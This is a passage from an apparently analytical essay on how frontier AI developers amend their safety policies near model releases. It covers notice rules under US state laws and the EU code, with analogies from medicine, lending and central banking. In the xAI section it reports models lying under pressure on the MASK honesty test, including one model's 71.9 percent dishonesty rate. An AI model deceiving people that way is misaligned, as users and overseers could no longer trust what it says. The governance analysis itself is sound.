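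Which release matters also depends on what the company knew when it changed its policy. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy came two days before Claude Opus 4.8 and 14 days before Claude Mythos 5. The new definition of CB-2 mattered more for Mythos 5, so the longer gap is more troubling if Anthropic had biology results for that model by May 26. OpenAI's one-day gap is the shortest in the table apart from Meta's, but the new release limit probably made no difference to o3.

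Outsiders rarely know when a developer received its results, though companies sometimes publish clues. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic admitted that AI R&D-4 was becoming harder to rule out. A company trying to hide an evasion would have been less likely to say so publicly just before deleting the threshold.

### xAI set a limit that Grok 4 already met

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave outsiders an unusually clear view of a limit and a test result together. In its first final safety policy, dated August 20, 2025, xAI (2025) promised to keep the dishonesty rate of any system it deployed below "1 out of 2 on MASK." On the same date, in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), it reported that Grok 4 had a rate of 0.43 on that test.

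MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model lies under pressure. xAI asks the model a question in a situation where lying would help it, asks again in a neutral setting, and counts a lie if the first answer contradicts what the model otherwise appears to believe. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

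xAI had released Grok 4 in July without publishing a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). It therefore announced its limit for deployment after deploying the model, along with a score that met the limit by seven percentage points. Grok 4 got that score with a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message) that included an instruction to be honest. xAI said that adding the system prompt sharply reduced deception, but it did not publish the score without it, which might have missed the limit.

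The matching dates do not prove that xAI chose the limit to suit Grok 4. One in two is a natural round number that someone at the company might have proposed before anyone ran the test. But whatever xAI's motive, the limit could not have constrained Grok 4. It is also very lenient, because a model can pass by being vague. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on LessWrong, Grok 2 lied on 63 percent of the questions but answered honestly on only 14 percent, because evasive answers and questions on which the model has no real belief count as neither. The critique also argued that lying under instructions has little to do with whether an AI system would pursue goals of its own, the risk xAI was using the test to control.

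A limit that a company sets after seeing a model's results can still constrain later models. A week after xAI set this one, it announced Grok Code Fast 1, whose dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent exceeded the limit. xAI argued that the model was weaker than Grok 4 and that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. This may be a reasonable view of the risk, but the policy had no exception for weaker or more specialized models. According to the critique, xAI did not directly acknowledge the violation.

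xAI repeated the limit in the same words in its December revision, four months after exceeding it. This is some evidence against the idea that xAI adjusts its rules to fit its scores, though it had little reason to adjust a rule that had not stopped it. A count of late amendments would not include this episode, because xAI broke its policy without changing the limit.

### Changing the test and keeping the limit

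xAI later changed how it measured honesty. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), dated April 7, it used "a modified version" of MASK, and in xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* it reported a test called MASK-Rectified. It may have been repairing flawed questions, which would be a good reason. But the same limit on a different test is in effect a different limit. Imagine a model that lies on 550 of 1,000 questions and so fails at 55 percent. If the developer removes 200 flawed questions, and the model had lied on all of them, it now lies on 350 of 800 and passes at 44 percent. There is no evidence that xAI's changes had this effect, but a reader comparing only the policies would not know to ask. The developer could check by scoring one model on both versions of the test and publishing both results.

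The change between xAI's draft and its final policy was more worrying. The February 2025 draft covered only "future models not currently in development" (xAI, 2025), so it exempted whatever the company was about to release. xAI promised an update within three months and took six. According to the critique, the biggest difference was that the final policy left out the draft's thresholds for test results, and Grok 4's cybersecurity scores were well above the draft's example thresholds. xAI published those scores on the same day as the final policy, so it had a model that exceeded the thresholds when it dropped them.

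This is less damning because xAI never put the draft into effect and because, according to the critique, the draft's thresholds might have applied to a model's behavior with safeguards in place. In that case, a high score without safeguards would not have crossed them. xAI also relied on outside tests, which it said had found Grok 4 weaker than a human professional at carrying out complete cyberattacks. The model card originally named the UK's AI Security Institute as the tester. xAI removed the name a day or two later without announcing it or changing the "last updated" date, which shows that even the date printed on a document can be wrong.

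### Meta changed its policy on launch day

Meta's amendment is the most suspicious in the table if judged only by its date, because Meta published it on the day it launched Muse Spark. The amendment's text makes it look much less suspicious.

Meta did loosen one commitment, at least in form. Under version 1.1 of its framework, Meta would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Meta rated such models Critical. In version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the instruction for Critical models is "Develop with Mitigations." Meta may continue only if the danger is at an acceptable level, which the main text defines as having working safeguards that bring the risk down to Moderate or lower. Meta would still have to stop if it could not find such safeguards, so the change is smaller than it looks.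 But Meta now presents continuing as the normal outcome. Its announcement called the framework "more rigorous" and did not mention this change.

The company also widened the Critical category, keeping the old test but adding models that could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario during further development. It added loss of control as a third area of risk, next to cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and promised to publish a report on its risk assessments with each major release.

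Readers can also use the new text to estimate whether the old rule would have applied. Version 2 keeps the old test for Critical, so a model that falls below Critical now would probably have fallen below it before. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) described an updated model that reached High before Meta applied its safeguards. Muse Spark was presumably no more dangerous than its successor, so the old rule on stopping development was probably not about to apply to it. Anthropic's rewritten CB-2 threshold did not allow the same inference.

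### Google DeepMind tightened its framework

None of the accounts of Google DeepMind's three updates reports that the company loosened a commitment just before a release. The evidence is best for version 3.1, from April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI team member writing in a personal capacity, compared that version with earlier ones and judged it a meaningful improvement.

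The reviewer described two main changes in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, which is built around "critical capability levels," the company's name for capability thresholds. The first added lower levels that call for an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a model could cause significant but not yet severe harm. The second raised the recommended security for models that people could misuse, adding measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. Eleven months earlier, Anthropic had reduced the protection against insiders that its own policy required. The reviewer complained that the framework's governance section was thin, that it did not explain the difference between "significant" and "severe" harm, and that it did not guarantee outside experts a role.

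The evidence on the earlier updates is weaker because it comes mainly from the company's own descriptions. Semafor reported that version 2.0 added ways to deal with deceptive models. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that version 3.0 would cover harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. They also extended safety reviews to large internal uses of models that can advance AI research. But they said they had "sharpened" their definitions of critical levels to focus on the most serious threats, which could have made the definitions narrower. Comparing the old and new definitions would show whether any level became harder to reach.

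Google DeepMind can also adjust some of its limits without amending its policy. It sets an "alert threshold" a little below each critical level, to warn it that a model may soon reach that level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to move the threshold if it judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is a sensible way to correct a warning that came too early. But the company would be moving the threshold after seeing the test results, and since it would not have to publish a new version of its framework, outsiders would have no date to compare with the model's release.

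## What notice and reasons must a developer give when it amends its policy?

Outsiders can compare an old rule with a new one and object in time only if the developer publishes both before the model comes out. Until recently, developers decided for themselves how much notice to give. California and the European Union now have rules on notice, and New York and Illinois will follow, but none of them requires a developer to tell the public before it changes its policy.

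### Who approves a change, and when does the public hear of it?

Anthropic's board must approve every amendment after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made the proposals. The amendment clause lets the Trust give its opinion but not block a change. Anthropic's promise to the public has varied more:

| Version | When Anthropic must publish a change | What it must record |
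|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Before implementing it | The update, in the policy itself |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2025) | "before any changes take effect" | Any differences from the previous text, in a changelog |
| 3.4 (2026) | "prior to or on its effective date" | The differences from the previous text, in a changelog |

None of these versions sets a minimum period of notice. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to publish a change before applying it, even if only a minute before. Version 3.4 allows Anthropic to apply a change in the morning and publish it that afternoon, so a rule can be in force for part of a day before the public sees it. The changelog does not mention the new wording.

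Version 1.0 also had a stricter procedure for large changes. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes Anthropic's promise to loosen its restrictions substantially in an emergency only "in consultation with governmental authorities," and to make its case publicly as far as possible. Anthropic dropped the government consultation in version 2.0. Under that version's exception for reckless rivals, Anthropic had to admit how dangerous the situation was if it lowered a safeguard because of a rival. If it lowered the same safeguard because it had changed its mind, as it did when it excluded insiders in May 2025, it needed only a changelog entry.

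In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to commission, about once a year, an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer could confirm that the board approved an amendment and that the company published it on time. The review does not cover whether the amendment was wise, and Anthropic does not promise to publish the results.

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind promises in its framework to give the public advance notice of a change. OpenAI's leadership decides on changes to its Preparedness Framework, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, though a review need not lead to a new version. Google DeepMind also plans to review its framework at least once a year.

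### What a redline shows

A redline is a copy of the new policy with every deletion and insertion marked, whereas a changelog contains only what the developer chose to mention. Anthropic left a postponed deadline out of its October 2024 changelog, and OpenAI left out the change to fine-tuned testing that Steven Adler noticed. A redline would have shown both changes, and it would also let readers quickly find the new wording of Anthropic's amendment clause.

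Redlines help most when a developer describes its changes vaguely. In its May 2026 changelog entry, Anthropic wrote that the amendment "refines our approach to off-cycle updates", which are the analyses of individual models that it publishes between Risk Reports. Readers cannot tell from this whether Anthropic now has to publish more or less. The July 2026 entry is much clearer. For example, Anthropic explained that fewer employees would be guaranteed fully unredacted reports, and why.

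But a redline doesn't show why the text changed, and it marks important deletions the same way as punctuation fixes. It is also not very useful for a complete rewrite like version 3.0, where nearly all the text is marked. A table comparing old and new commitments would help readers more.

A redline also doesn't show changes made outside the policy's text. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to keep its unpublished list of dangerous weapons-related capabilities up to date. If the company had removed a capability from the list, a model might no longer have needed ASL-3, even though the policy's text would have stayed the same. There is no evidence that this happened, but outsiders could not have noticed if it had.

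### When is a change "minor"?

In its October 2024 changelog, under the heading "Clarified ASL-3 and ASL-2 security threat models," Anthropic reported that it had removed a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation attacks, in which someone trains another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic reasoned that its ASL-2 models had not yet reached dangerous levels. That is a fair reason to remove the commitment, but the heading mislabels the removal as a clarification.

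The next entry also began with "Clarified." In it, Anthropic said that for its own staff and sufficiently trusted users, it would now require access controls and monitoring instead of testing the model's safeguards with intensive attacks. In April 2026, it called its changes "mostly clarificatory," even though one of them redefined automated research.

These labels matter because most people will not read two versions of a 20-page policy. A journalist who sees "minor updates" will probably not look further. The labels may also matter legally, because the state laws require a justification only for a "material" modification. A company that calls a change minor is in effect claiming that it does not have to justify the change.

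Anthropic considers a Risk Report "significantly redacted" if the redactions leave out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important in evaluating the overall risk. It could use the same test to decide whether an amendment is significant. The insider exclusion would probably have counted as significant, given Ryan Greenblatt's objections.

### California: publish and justify within 30 days

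California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, so it was in force for eight of the sixteen amendments listed earlier. Its main duties apply to developers that make very large models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer makes a "material modification," it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

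The law does not define "material modification," as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. The 30-day disclosure period most naturally runs from the date of the change, so a developer could amend its framework, release a model the next week, and tell the public about the amendment two weeks after that. The developer does not have to notify a regulator first, and no official can refuse the change.

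SB 53 does not set minimum safeguards. A developer may replace a strict rule with a weak one if it publishes the new text and gives a reason. The law has no standard for how good the reason must be, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A good-faith statement is exempt if it was reasonable when made.

A developer's own amendment clause can be stricter than the law. SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its framework how it updates the framework, and to follow what it has written. If a developer commits in its framework to publish any change before it takes effect, publishing ten days afterward breaks the framework, even though it meets the 30-day deadline.

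Under SB 53, the state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to comply with its own framework. The law therefore discourages developers from breaking their commitments, but it may unintentionally encourage them to make late amendments. Suppose a developer has promised 30 days of outside testing but has time for only 10 before launch. It would break the law by launching anyway, but if it first changed "30" to "10," it would only have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

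The penalty is too small for this effect to be strong. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably matter more.

Employees may be the best source of evidence. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. Some of these employees would know whether the company changed a rule before or after it saw a model's test results.

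### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. The new version closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Pozza, Scott and White (2026) say it requires developers to update their frameworks every year, or sooner after a material modification. The law probably gives developers the same 30 days as California's.

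New York's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The original law would have allowed $10 million and $30 million. Enforcement begins in January 2027.

SB 315, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses almost exactly California's wording on amendments. It also leaves "material modification" undefined and gives developers 30 days. Its duties concerning frameworks begin in January 2028.

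Illinois differs mainly in requiring a yearly independent audit. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor then reports any material departures from the law's requirements and the reasons for them. The developer must publish the report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

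Because the law requires developers to comply with their frameworks, an auditor could check whether a company broke a rule before amending it. In California and New York, such a violation might be discovered only through an investigation or a whistleblower.

### The European code tells the regulator first

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign its safety and security chapter use it to show that they meet their duties under the binding AI Act. Each time a signatory updates its framework, even if the change is not material, it must include a version number, the date, and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

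The signatory must give the EU's AI Office access to the unredacted update within five business days of confirming it. The public is entitled only to a summarized version of the framework and its updates, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The code does not let the AI Office veto an amendment. But under the AI Act, the European Commission could act against an amendment's effects by requiring the developer to add safeguards, or by restricting or withdrawing the model. It can also fine a developer that breaches the Act up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million.

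| | Changes covered | Who hears, and when | Can anyone refuse the change? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Material modifications, undefined | The public, within 30 days | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | Material modifications | The public, probably within 30 days | Apparently not | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | Material modifications, undefined | The public, within 30 days | No | By the Attorney General and the state emergency agency |
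| EU code | All updates | The AI Office, within five business days | No, but the Commission can act against the model | Fines under the AI Act |

### Does the law cover Anthropic's policy at all?

Anthropic may be able to amend its Responsible Scaling Policy without triggering any of these duties. The company says in version 3.4 that the policy may serve to meet some regulatory requirements, but that it handles requirements that go beyond or differ from the policy in separate documents. GovAI notes that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations.

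SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks." The Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that description. But the law requires a developer to publish and follow "a" framework, without specifying that every document fitting the definition counts. If only the compliance framework counts, Anthropic could delete a promise from the Responsible Scaling Policy without having to justify the change under SB 53, unless it also materially changed the compliance framework.

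There are good reasons to keep the documents separate. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence, while California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company would also promise less if it could be fined for breaking any voluntary commitment. The drawback is that the most contested commitments, such as Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model, are in the voluntary document.

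Despite the separation, the policy is still partly subject to California law, which bans developers from making misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, wherever they make them. If Anthropic seriously misdescribed a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, the Attorney General might have a case even if the change required no justification.

OpenAI also keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so whether California would require it to justify a change to the Preparedness Framework depends on which document counts as its framework under state law.

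### The insider exclusion under each set of rules

Suppose that all these laws had been in force in May 2025, that they covered Anthropic and Claude Opus 4, and that the footnote on insiders was part of the framework the law required. Suppose also that Anthropic confirmed the amendment on May 14, the day it took effect. The deadlines would have been:

| Rule | Latest date for disclosure | Compared with the release on May 22 |
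|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's clause at the time | Before the change took effect on May 14 | At least eight days before |
| Anthropic's clause in version 3.4 | May 14 | Eight days before |
| EU code | May 21, to the AI Office | One day before |
| California and Illinois | June 13 | 22 days after |
| New York, if it also allows 30 days | June 13 | 22 days after |

Anthropic published the change and its reasons on May 14, sooner than any of the laws would have required.

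The change was probably material, even though Anthropic called it minor. California and Illinois both require a framework to cover how the developer protects unreleased model weights from "internal or external parties," and the amendment reduced the number of internal parties Anthropic had to protect against. But Anthropic's changelog entry would almost certainly have counted as a justification, because it gave a reason for each of the two relevant thresholds and the laws do not require the reasons to be persuasive.

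The European rules might have caused more difficulty. The code requires a developer's security goal to address insider threats, and Anthropic's new footnote covered only insiders without access to the systems that process the weights. The AI Office could have asked whether this was enough. But it might have received the text only a day before the release, and it would have needed to use its powers under the AI Act to force a change.

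The state laws would have mattered more for what Anthropic did before the amendment than for the amendment itself. If Anthropic had been storing Opus 4 without the security that the old footnote required, it would already have violated its framework, and changing the footnote would not have undone that. California's Attorney General could have sought a penalty. In Illinois, an auditor would have had access to the relevant records even if no one had accused the company. None of the four regimes would have let an official block the amendment.

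### Who can complain?

Under California's law, only the Attorney General can sue over an amendment. Illinois's law does not provide for private lawsuits either, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. There appears to have been no public enforcement action over an amendment so far. Researchers, journalists and former employees have instead complained publicly.

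*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* included a mistaken complaint that Anthropic, when it tested Claude 3 Opus, had treated its old threshold for autonomous replication as only an early warning without amending the policy. Another reader compared the documents and found that the threshold applied to a whole class of tasks, while the early warning applied to five samples, so Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy. The critic apologized and corrected the claim elsewhere.

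A redline would not have prevented this mistake, because the dispute was about what the existing text meant. An attorney general suing over that text would first have had to convince a court that it set a clear rule.

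## How do medicine, lending and central banking handle late changes to rules?

Nobody outside an AI company can block an amendment to its safety policy, so outsiders can only judge afterward whether a late change was honest. Medical researchers, banks and central banks have dealt with similar problems for decades. They all allow late changes, but under conditions that AI developers mostly do not face.

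### Why do researchers register what they will measure?

A clinical trial measures outcomes, such as deaths, blood pressure or days spent in the hospital. Researchers choose one or two primary outcomes to judge whether the treatment worked, and usually a longer list of secondary ones. In the United States and many other places, the law requires them to list both kinds in a public, time-stamped registry at the start of the trial.

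Registering a trial's main outcome in advance helps protect readers against chance results. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure 12 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of showing an effect by accident. The chance that at least one shows an effect is about 46 percent (1 − 0.95¹²). Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the data can report that one and omit the rest. Readers can detect this by comparing the reported outcome with the registered one.

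Partway through a trial, researchers sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome they measure, for instance because a blood test turns out to be unreliable. In a blinded trial, patients and researchers don't know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo until the end, so researchers who drop the test before then can't be doing it because it makes the drug look bad. If they drop it afterward, the reason may be just as good, but nobody can rule out that the results prompted the change.

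### What did COMPare find?

Researchers are supposed to disclose the change whether or not they were blinded. Under CONSORT, a set of guidelines that 585 journals endorse, they should declare in the published paper any change to the outcomes since the trial began, and give reasons. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked whether five leading medical journals, all listed as endorsing CONSORT, hold researchers to this.

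The team examined all 67 trials that the five journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015. For each trial, they looked for a protocol from before the trial began or, if there was none, the registry entry from that time. They then searched the paper for every outcome listed there. If a paper openly declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported, without judging the reason or guessing at motives.

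| | Specified in advance | Reported anywhere in the paper | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary outcomes | 97 | 78 | 19 |
| Secondary outcomes | 818 | 451 | 367 |

The papers also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, more than five per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction. Published figures for the project vary. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, for example, gives 354 missing outcomes and 357 added, presumably from an earlier count.

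Much of this was probably carelessness. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which outcome switching favored statistically significant results in about half the trials checked for this, though the reviewers thought the true share was higher. Undeclared changes are so common in medicine that one by itself is weak evidence of intent. The same caution applies to the changes that Anthropic and OpenAI left out of their changelogs.

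At the end of its own study, the COMPare team also added two outcomes that were not in its protocol. The team identified both in its paper and explained why it added them. One was the number of trials with a public protocol, added because some editors had claimed that protocols were more reliable than registries.

### How did the journals reply?

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received. *The Lancet* printed 16 of its 20, after an average of 150 days. The other two journals published all seven of theirs online.

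In their defense, editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that specifying outcomes in advance is "not an altar at which to worship," because the original plan can turn out to be wrong. That is true, but CONSORT already allows changes if researchers declare them. Editors at *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said they lacked the space to report every outcome, although the papers in the study included hundreds that had not been specified in advance.

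The *New England Journal* also argued that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registry and the protocol. The COMPare team took between one and seven hours to do this for each trial, and only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol dating from before the trial started. An AI developer that publishes two versions of its policy and leaves readers to find the differences relies on the same argument.

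The test from medicine is whether people had already seen the results when they changed the rule for judging them. If they had, they should also report the result under the old rule, much as a trial paper should still report the outcome the researchers originally registered. Anthropic's summary for Claude Mythos 5 falls short of this because it gave a result only under the new threshold for novel weapons.

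### AI developers are never blind

The comparison fails because AI developers all test their models repeatedly during training and see the results as they go. At Anthropic, the officers who propose amendments also judge those results.

A trial also has a clear beginning, when no results exist yet. A safety policy applies to one model after another, so the developer has almost always finished testing one model and started testing the next. An amendment made before the results for one model are known will usually come after the results for another.

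A developer could get closer to registration by fixing the rules for each model when training starts. It could still amend its policy at any time, but would judge that model by the version in force when training began. This would work less well if the developer already had a good idea of the model's likely capabilities, and it might mean applying a definition that everyone at the company now thought was wrong. Reporting the results under both the old and new versions would deal with the second problem.

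### Why do banks renegotiate almost every long loan?

A bank's loan contract with a company usually includes covenants, which are limits the borrower must keep to. Some restrict what the company may do, such as buying another firm or paying higher dividends. Others are financial, such as a promise to keep debt below four times yearly earnings. If the company breaks a financial covenant, the bank can demand its money back early and cancel any credit the company has not yet used.

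Suppose the company expects in May that its debt will reach 4.3 times earnings by the end of June. It calls the bank, which agrees to raise the limit to 4.5 for a year in return for a fee and a higher interest rate. The change comes weeks before the covenant would have bound and loosens the limit just enough for the borrower to pass. This is what a responsible borrower does, though a similar change to an AI safety policy would look terrible.

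Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, followed 1,000 loan agreements that listed US companies signed between 1996 and 2005. They used the companies' regulatory filings to find the first time that the two sides changed the amount, the interest margin or the length of each loan. Leaving out loans whose ending they could not observe, the longer a loan was meant to last, the more likely the parties were to change it:

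| Original length of the loan | Share renegotiated before it ended |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 27% |
| 1 to 3 years | 73% |
| 3 to 5 years | 94% |
| More than 5 years | 98% |

On average, the first renegotiation came after 538 days, less than halfway through the loan's original term. Where Roberts and Sufi had detailed data, renegotiation changed the loan's length by an average of about two years and its amount by an average of $193 million.

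Fewer than 18 percent of the renegotiations were connected with a broken covenant or a missed payment. More often, the parties had learned something new about the borrower's credit, investment opportunities or collateral, or conditions in the financial markets had changed. The interest margin rose in 29 percent of renegotiations and fell in 26 percent.

These figures do not show how often banks loosen a covenant just before a borrower would break it, because Roberts and Sufi did not count amendments that changed only the covenants. But Roberts found in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting* (2011) that the parties typically renegotiate a bank loan five times, or about every nine months, and significantly modify the covenants each time. He also concluded that borrowers accept strict terms because they know they can renegotiate them.

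That last finding supports AI developers' claim that they need to be able to amend their policies. A company that could never revise a promise would make only weak ones. Anthropic might not have published its strict 2023 rules if it had thought they were permanent.

### Who could have refused?

Frequent changes do little harm in lending because the borrower can't make them alone. Either side can insist on the existing contract, so any change must have suited both at the time, as Roberts and Sufi point out. When several banks share a loan, minor amendments usually need a simple majority of the lenders, while changes to the interest rate, length or collateral often need all of them. Most amendments also come with a fee.

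A useful question about any late amendment is therefore which of the people the rule protected could have refused it, and what they got for agreeing. The bank in the example could have refused, and it got a fee and more interest for agreeing.

An AI safety policy protects the public, but the public has no say in whether it is amended. Anthropic's board can refuse an amendment, but it is part of the company. Customers and investors have more influence over a developer than the public does, but many of them would benefit from an earlier launch. A bank can also see the borrower's accounts when it decides whether to accept a change, whereas the public would have to rely largely on the developer's own description of its model.

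Anthropic took on new reporting duties when it gave up its commitment to pause, but it offered no new commitment in return for the insider exclusion. Giving up the pause was a much larger change, but the exchange makes it look more like a loan renegotiation. However, Anthropic alone decided what the public would give up and receive, and a borrower who could do that would rarely offer much in return.

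### Why do governments break promises they meant to keep?

Economists who study central banking have examined why well-meaning people go back on their own rules. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a plan can be the best one when a government announces it but not when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this time inconsistency.

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better for nobody to build. The government announces that it will not pay for dams or levees there. If people believed this, they would stay away. But they realize that once the houses exist, the government will prefer to protect them, so they build, and the government pays for the levees.

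Their main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment depends on whether inflation is higher than people expected:

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

Here λ is a positive number that measures how strongly surprise inflation affects unemployment. Suppose that the natural rate is 5 percent, λ is 0.5 and people expect no inflation. If the central bank creates 4 percent inflation, unemployment falls to 5 + 0.5 × (0 − 4) = 3 percent. The lower unemployment tempts the central bank to create inflation, and the public knows this. Once people expect 4 percent inflation, unemployment returns to 5 percent, and the country has inflation without lower unemployment.

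The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), stressed that this problem arises even if the government wants exactly what its citizens want and nothing unforeseen happens. It said Kydland and Prescott's research led to the central bank reforms that many countries began in the early 1990s. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues used a newer model to estimate that a central bank does much more harm when it cannot commit itself than when it sticks to an inflation target.

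A safety policy can be time-inconsistent in the same way. A developer gets much of the benefit of a strict promise early, when it reassures regulators, attracts cautious employees and perhaps encourages rivals to make similar promises. The drawback comes later, when the promise holds back a model that is ready. By then the developer has had most of the benefit, so it may sincerely believe that dropping the promise is the best choice, even if it has learned nothing new since making it.

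This makes it harder to sort amendments into honest and dishonest ones, because a developer can honestly believe that a rule is no longer worth keeping and still be doing what the rule was supposed to prevent.

### When is it worth breaking the rule?

A rule that nobody can ever break is dangerous too, because a central bank that held to its inflation target during a banking panic could make the panic much worse. One solution is an escape clause. In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, which *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* summarizes, the government appoints a central banker who cares more about inflation than it does, but can overrule the banker at a cost. It does so only if

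loss from keeping the rule − loss from breaking it > cost of overruling

The left side is the gain from breaking the rule. In this invented example, the cost of overruling is 10:

| Situation | Loss if the rule stands | Loss if the government breaks it | Gain | Does the gain exceed 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government wants a boom before an election | 5 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Mild recession | 12 | 6 | 6 | No |
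| Banking panic | 60 | 20 | 40 | Yes |

If the penalty for breaking the rule were 2, the government would break it in all three situations, and nobody would believe in it. If the penalty were 50, the government would keep the rule even during the panic. The penalty has to be larger than the gain from breaking the rule in ordinary times and smaller than the gain in a real emergency. The government may not have to incur it, because a central banker who expects to be overruled in a panic will act before that happens. The bank therefore responds proportionately more strongly to large shocks than to small ones.

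The same test for an AI developer is whether it would still have made the change if it had to pay a substantial price that it had set before it knew which model the rule would delay. A developer that had found a serious mistake in its policy would probably pay, but one that wanted to launch two weeks earlier might not.

### What does it cost a developer to amend its policy?

Developers have no such price. *Why Do Institutions Matter? (Lohmann, 2003)* argues that rules are hard to break when an audience can notice and punish violations. Lohmann compares a man who asks a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him with a couple who say yes in church in front of their relatives. The couple's promise is harder to get out of because everyone present knows what they promised.

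The kind of audience also matters. Voters can vote a government out, but they follow only simple events, such as the firing of a central banker. The few specialists who follow a target for money supply growth can tell a justified exception from an excuse, but they have less power to punish.

AI safety policies mostly have the second kind of audience. Specialists had to explain what the footnote on insiders meant, and few other people would have noticed the change. This audience can also excuse an amendment, since even Oliver Habryka thought Anthropic was right to drop its old policy. But these critics can do little more than embarrass a developer, and the developer can reduce the embarrassment by calling a change minor.

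Anthropic's old exception for reckless rivals was an escape clause that the company had some reason to avoid, because using it meant acknowledging the overall danger. But the company could also amend the policy, which was easier. A developer with both options will tend to choose the easier one, and a benefit too small to justify using the exception may still justify an amendment. An escape clause therefore restrains a developer only if amending the rule is at least as hard as using the clause.

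Kydland and Prescott proposed a remedy that does not require anyone to set a price. They wanted rules simple enough that any departure would be obvious, and procedures that would make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. For example, they suggested that Congress could pass monetary and fiscal policy rules that would take effect only after two years.

Two years would be too long for AI companies, which often replace their policies sooner than that, but a shorter delay could work. With a 90-day wait before Anthropic could loosen a rule, the insider exclusion of May 14, 2025, would have taken effect on August 12, and the company would have had to release Claude Opus 4 under the old footnote or postpone the release. A delay would also hold up good changes, so a developer would need a way to fix a harmful rule quickly, and someone other than the developer would have to decide what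 counts as an emergency.

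## What separates a legitimate late change from an evasion?

People can agree on every fact about an amendment and still disagree about whether it was legitimate, because they have different ideas of what a safety policy is for. Most arguments about late amendments start from the idea that the policy is a working draft, a promise to the public, one company's contribution to industry-wide safety, or a record that outsiders can check.

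### A working draft

A developer writing its first safety policy has to make rules for models that do not exist yet, so some of the rules will be wrong. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives the fullest defense of changing them. Karnofsky published it in a personal capacity on the day Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. He had always thought of the 2023 policy as a first version, and would have pushed for a far less ambitious one if he had expected people to treat any loosening as dishonorable.

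In his view, a bad rule does harm beyond wasting effort. Employees who find a required safeguard unreasonable will follow its letter and ignore its purpose, and they may come to resent safety work in general. He wanted people to judge each change on its merits, without assuming that loosening a rule is wrong in itself. On this view, it is natural to make changes just before a threshold is reached, because that is when tests show what the threshold really measures.

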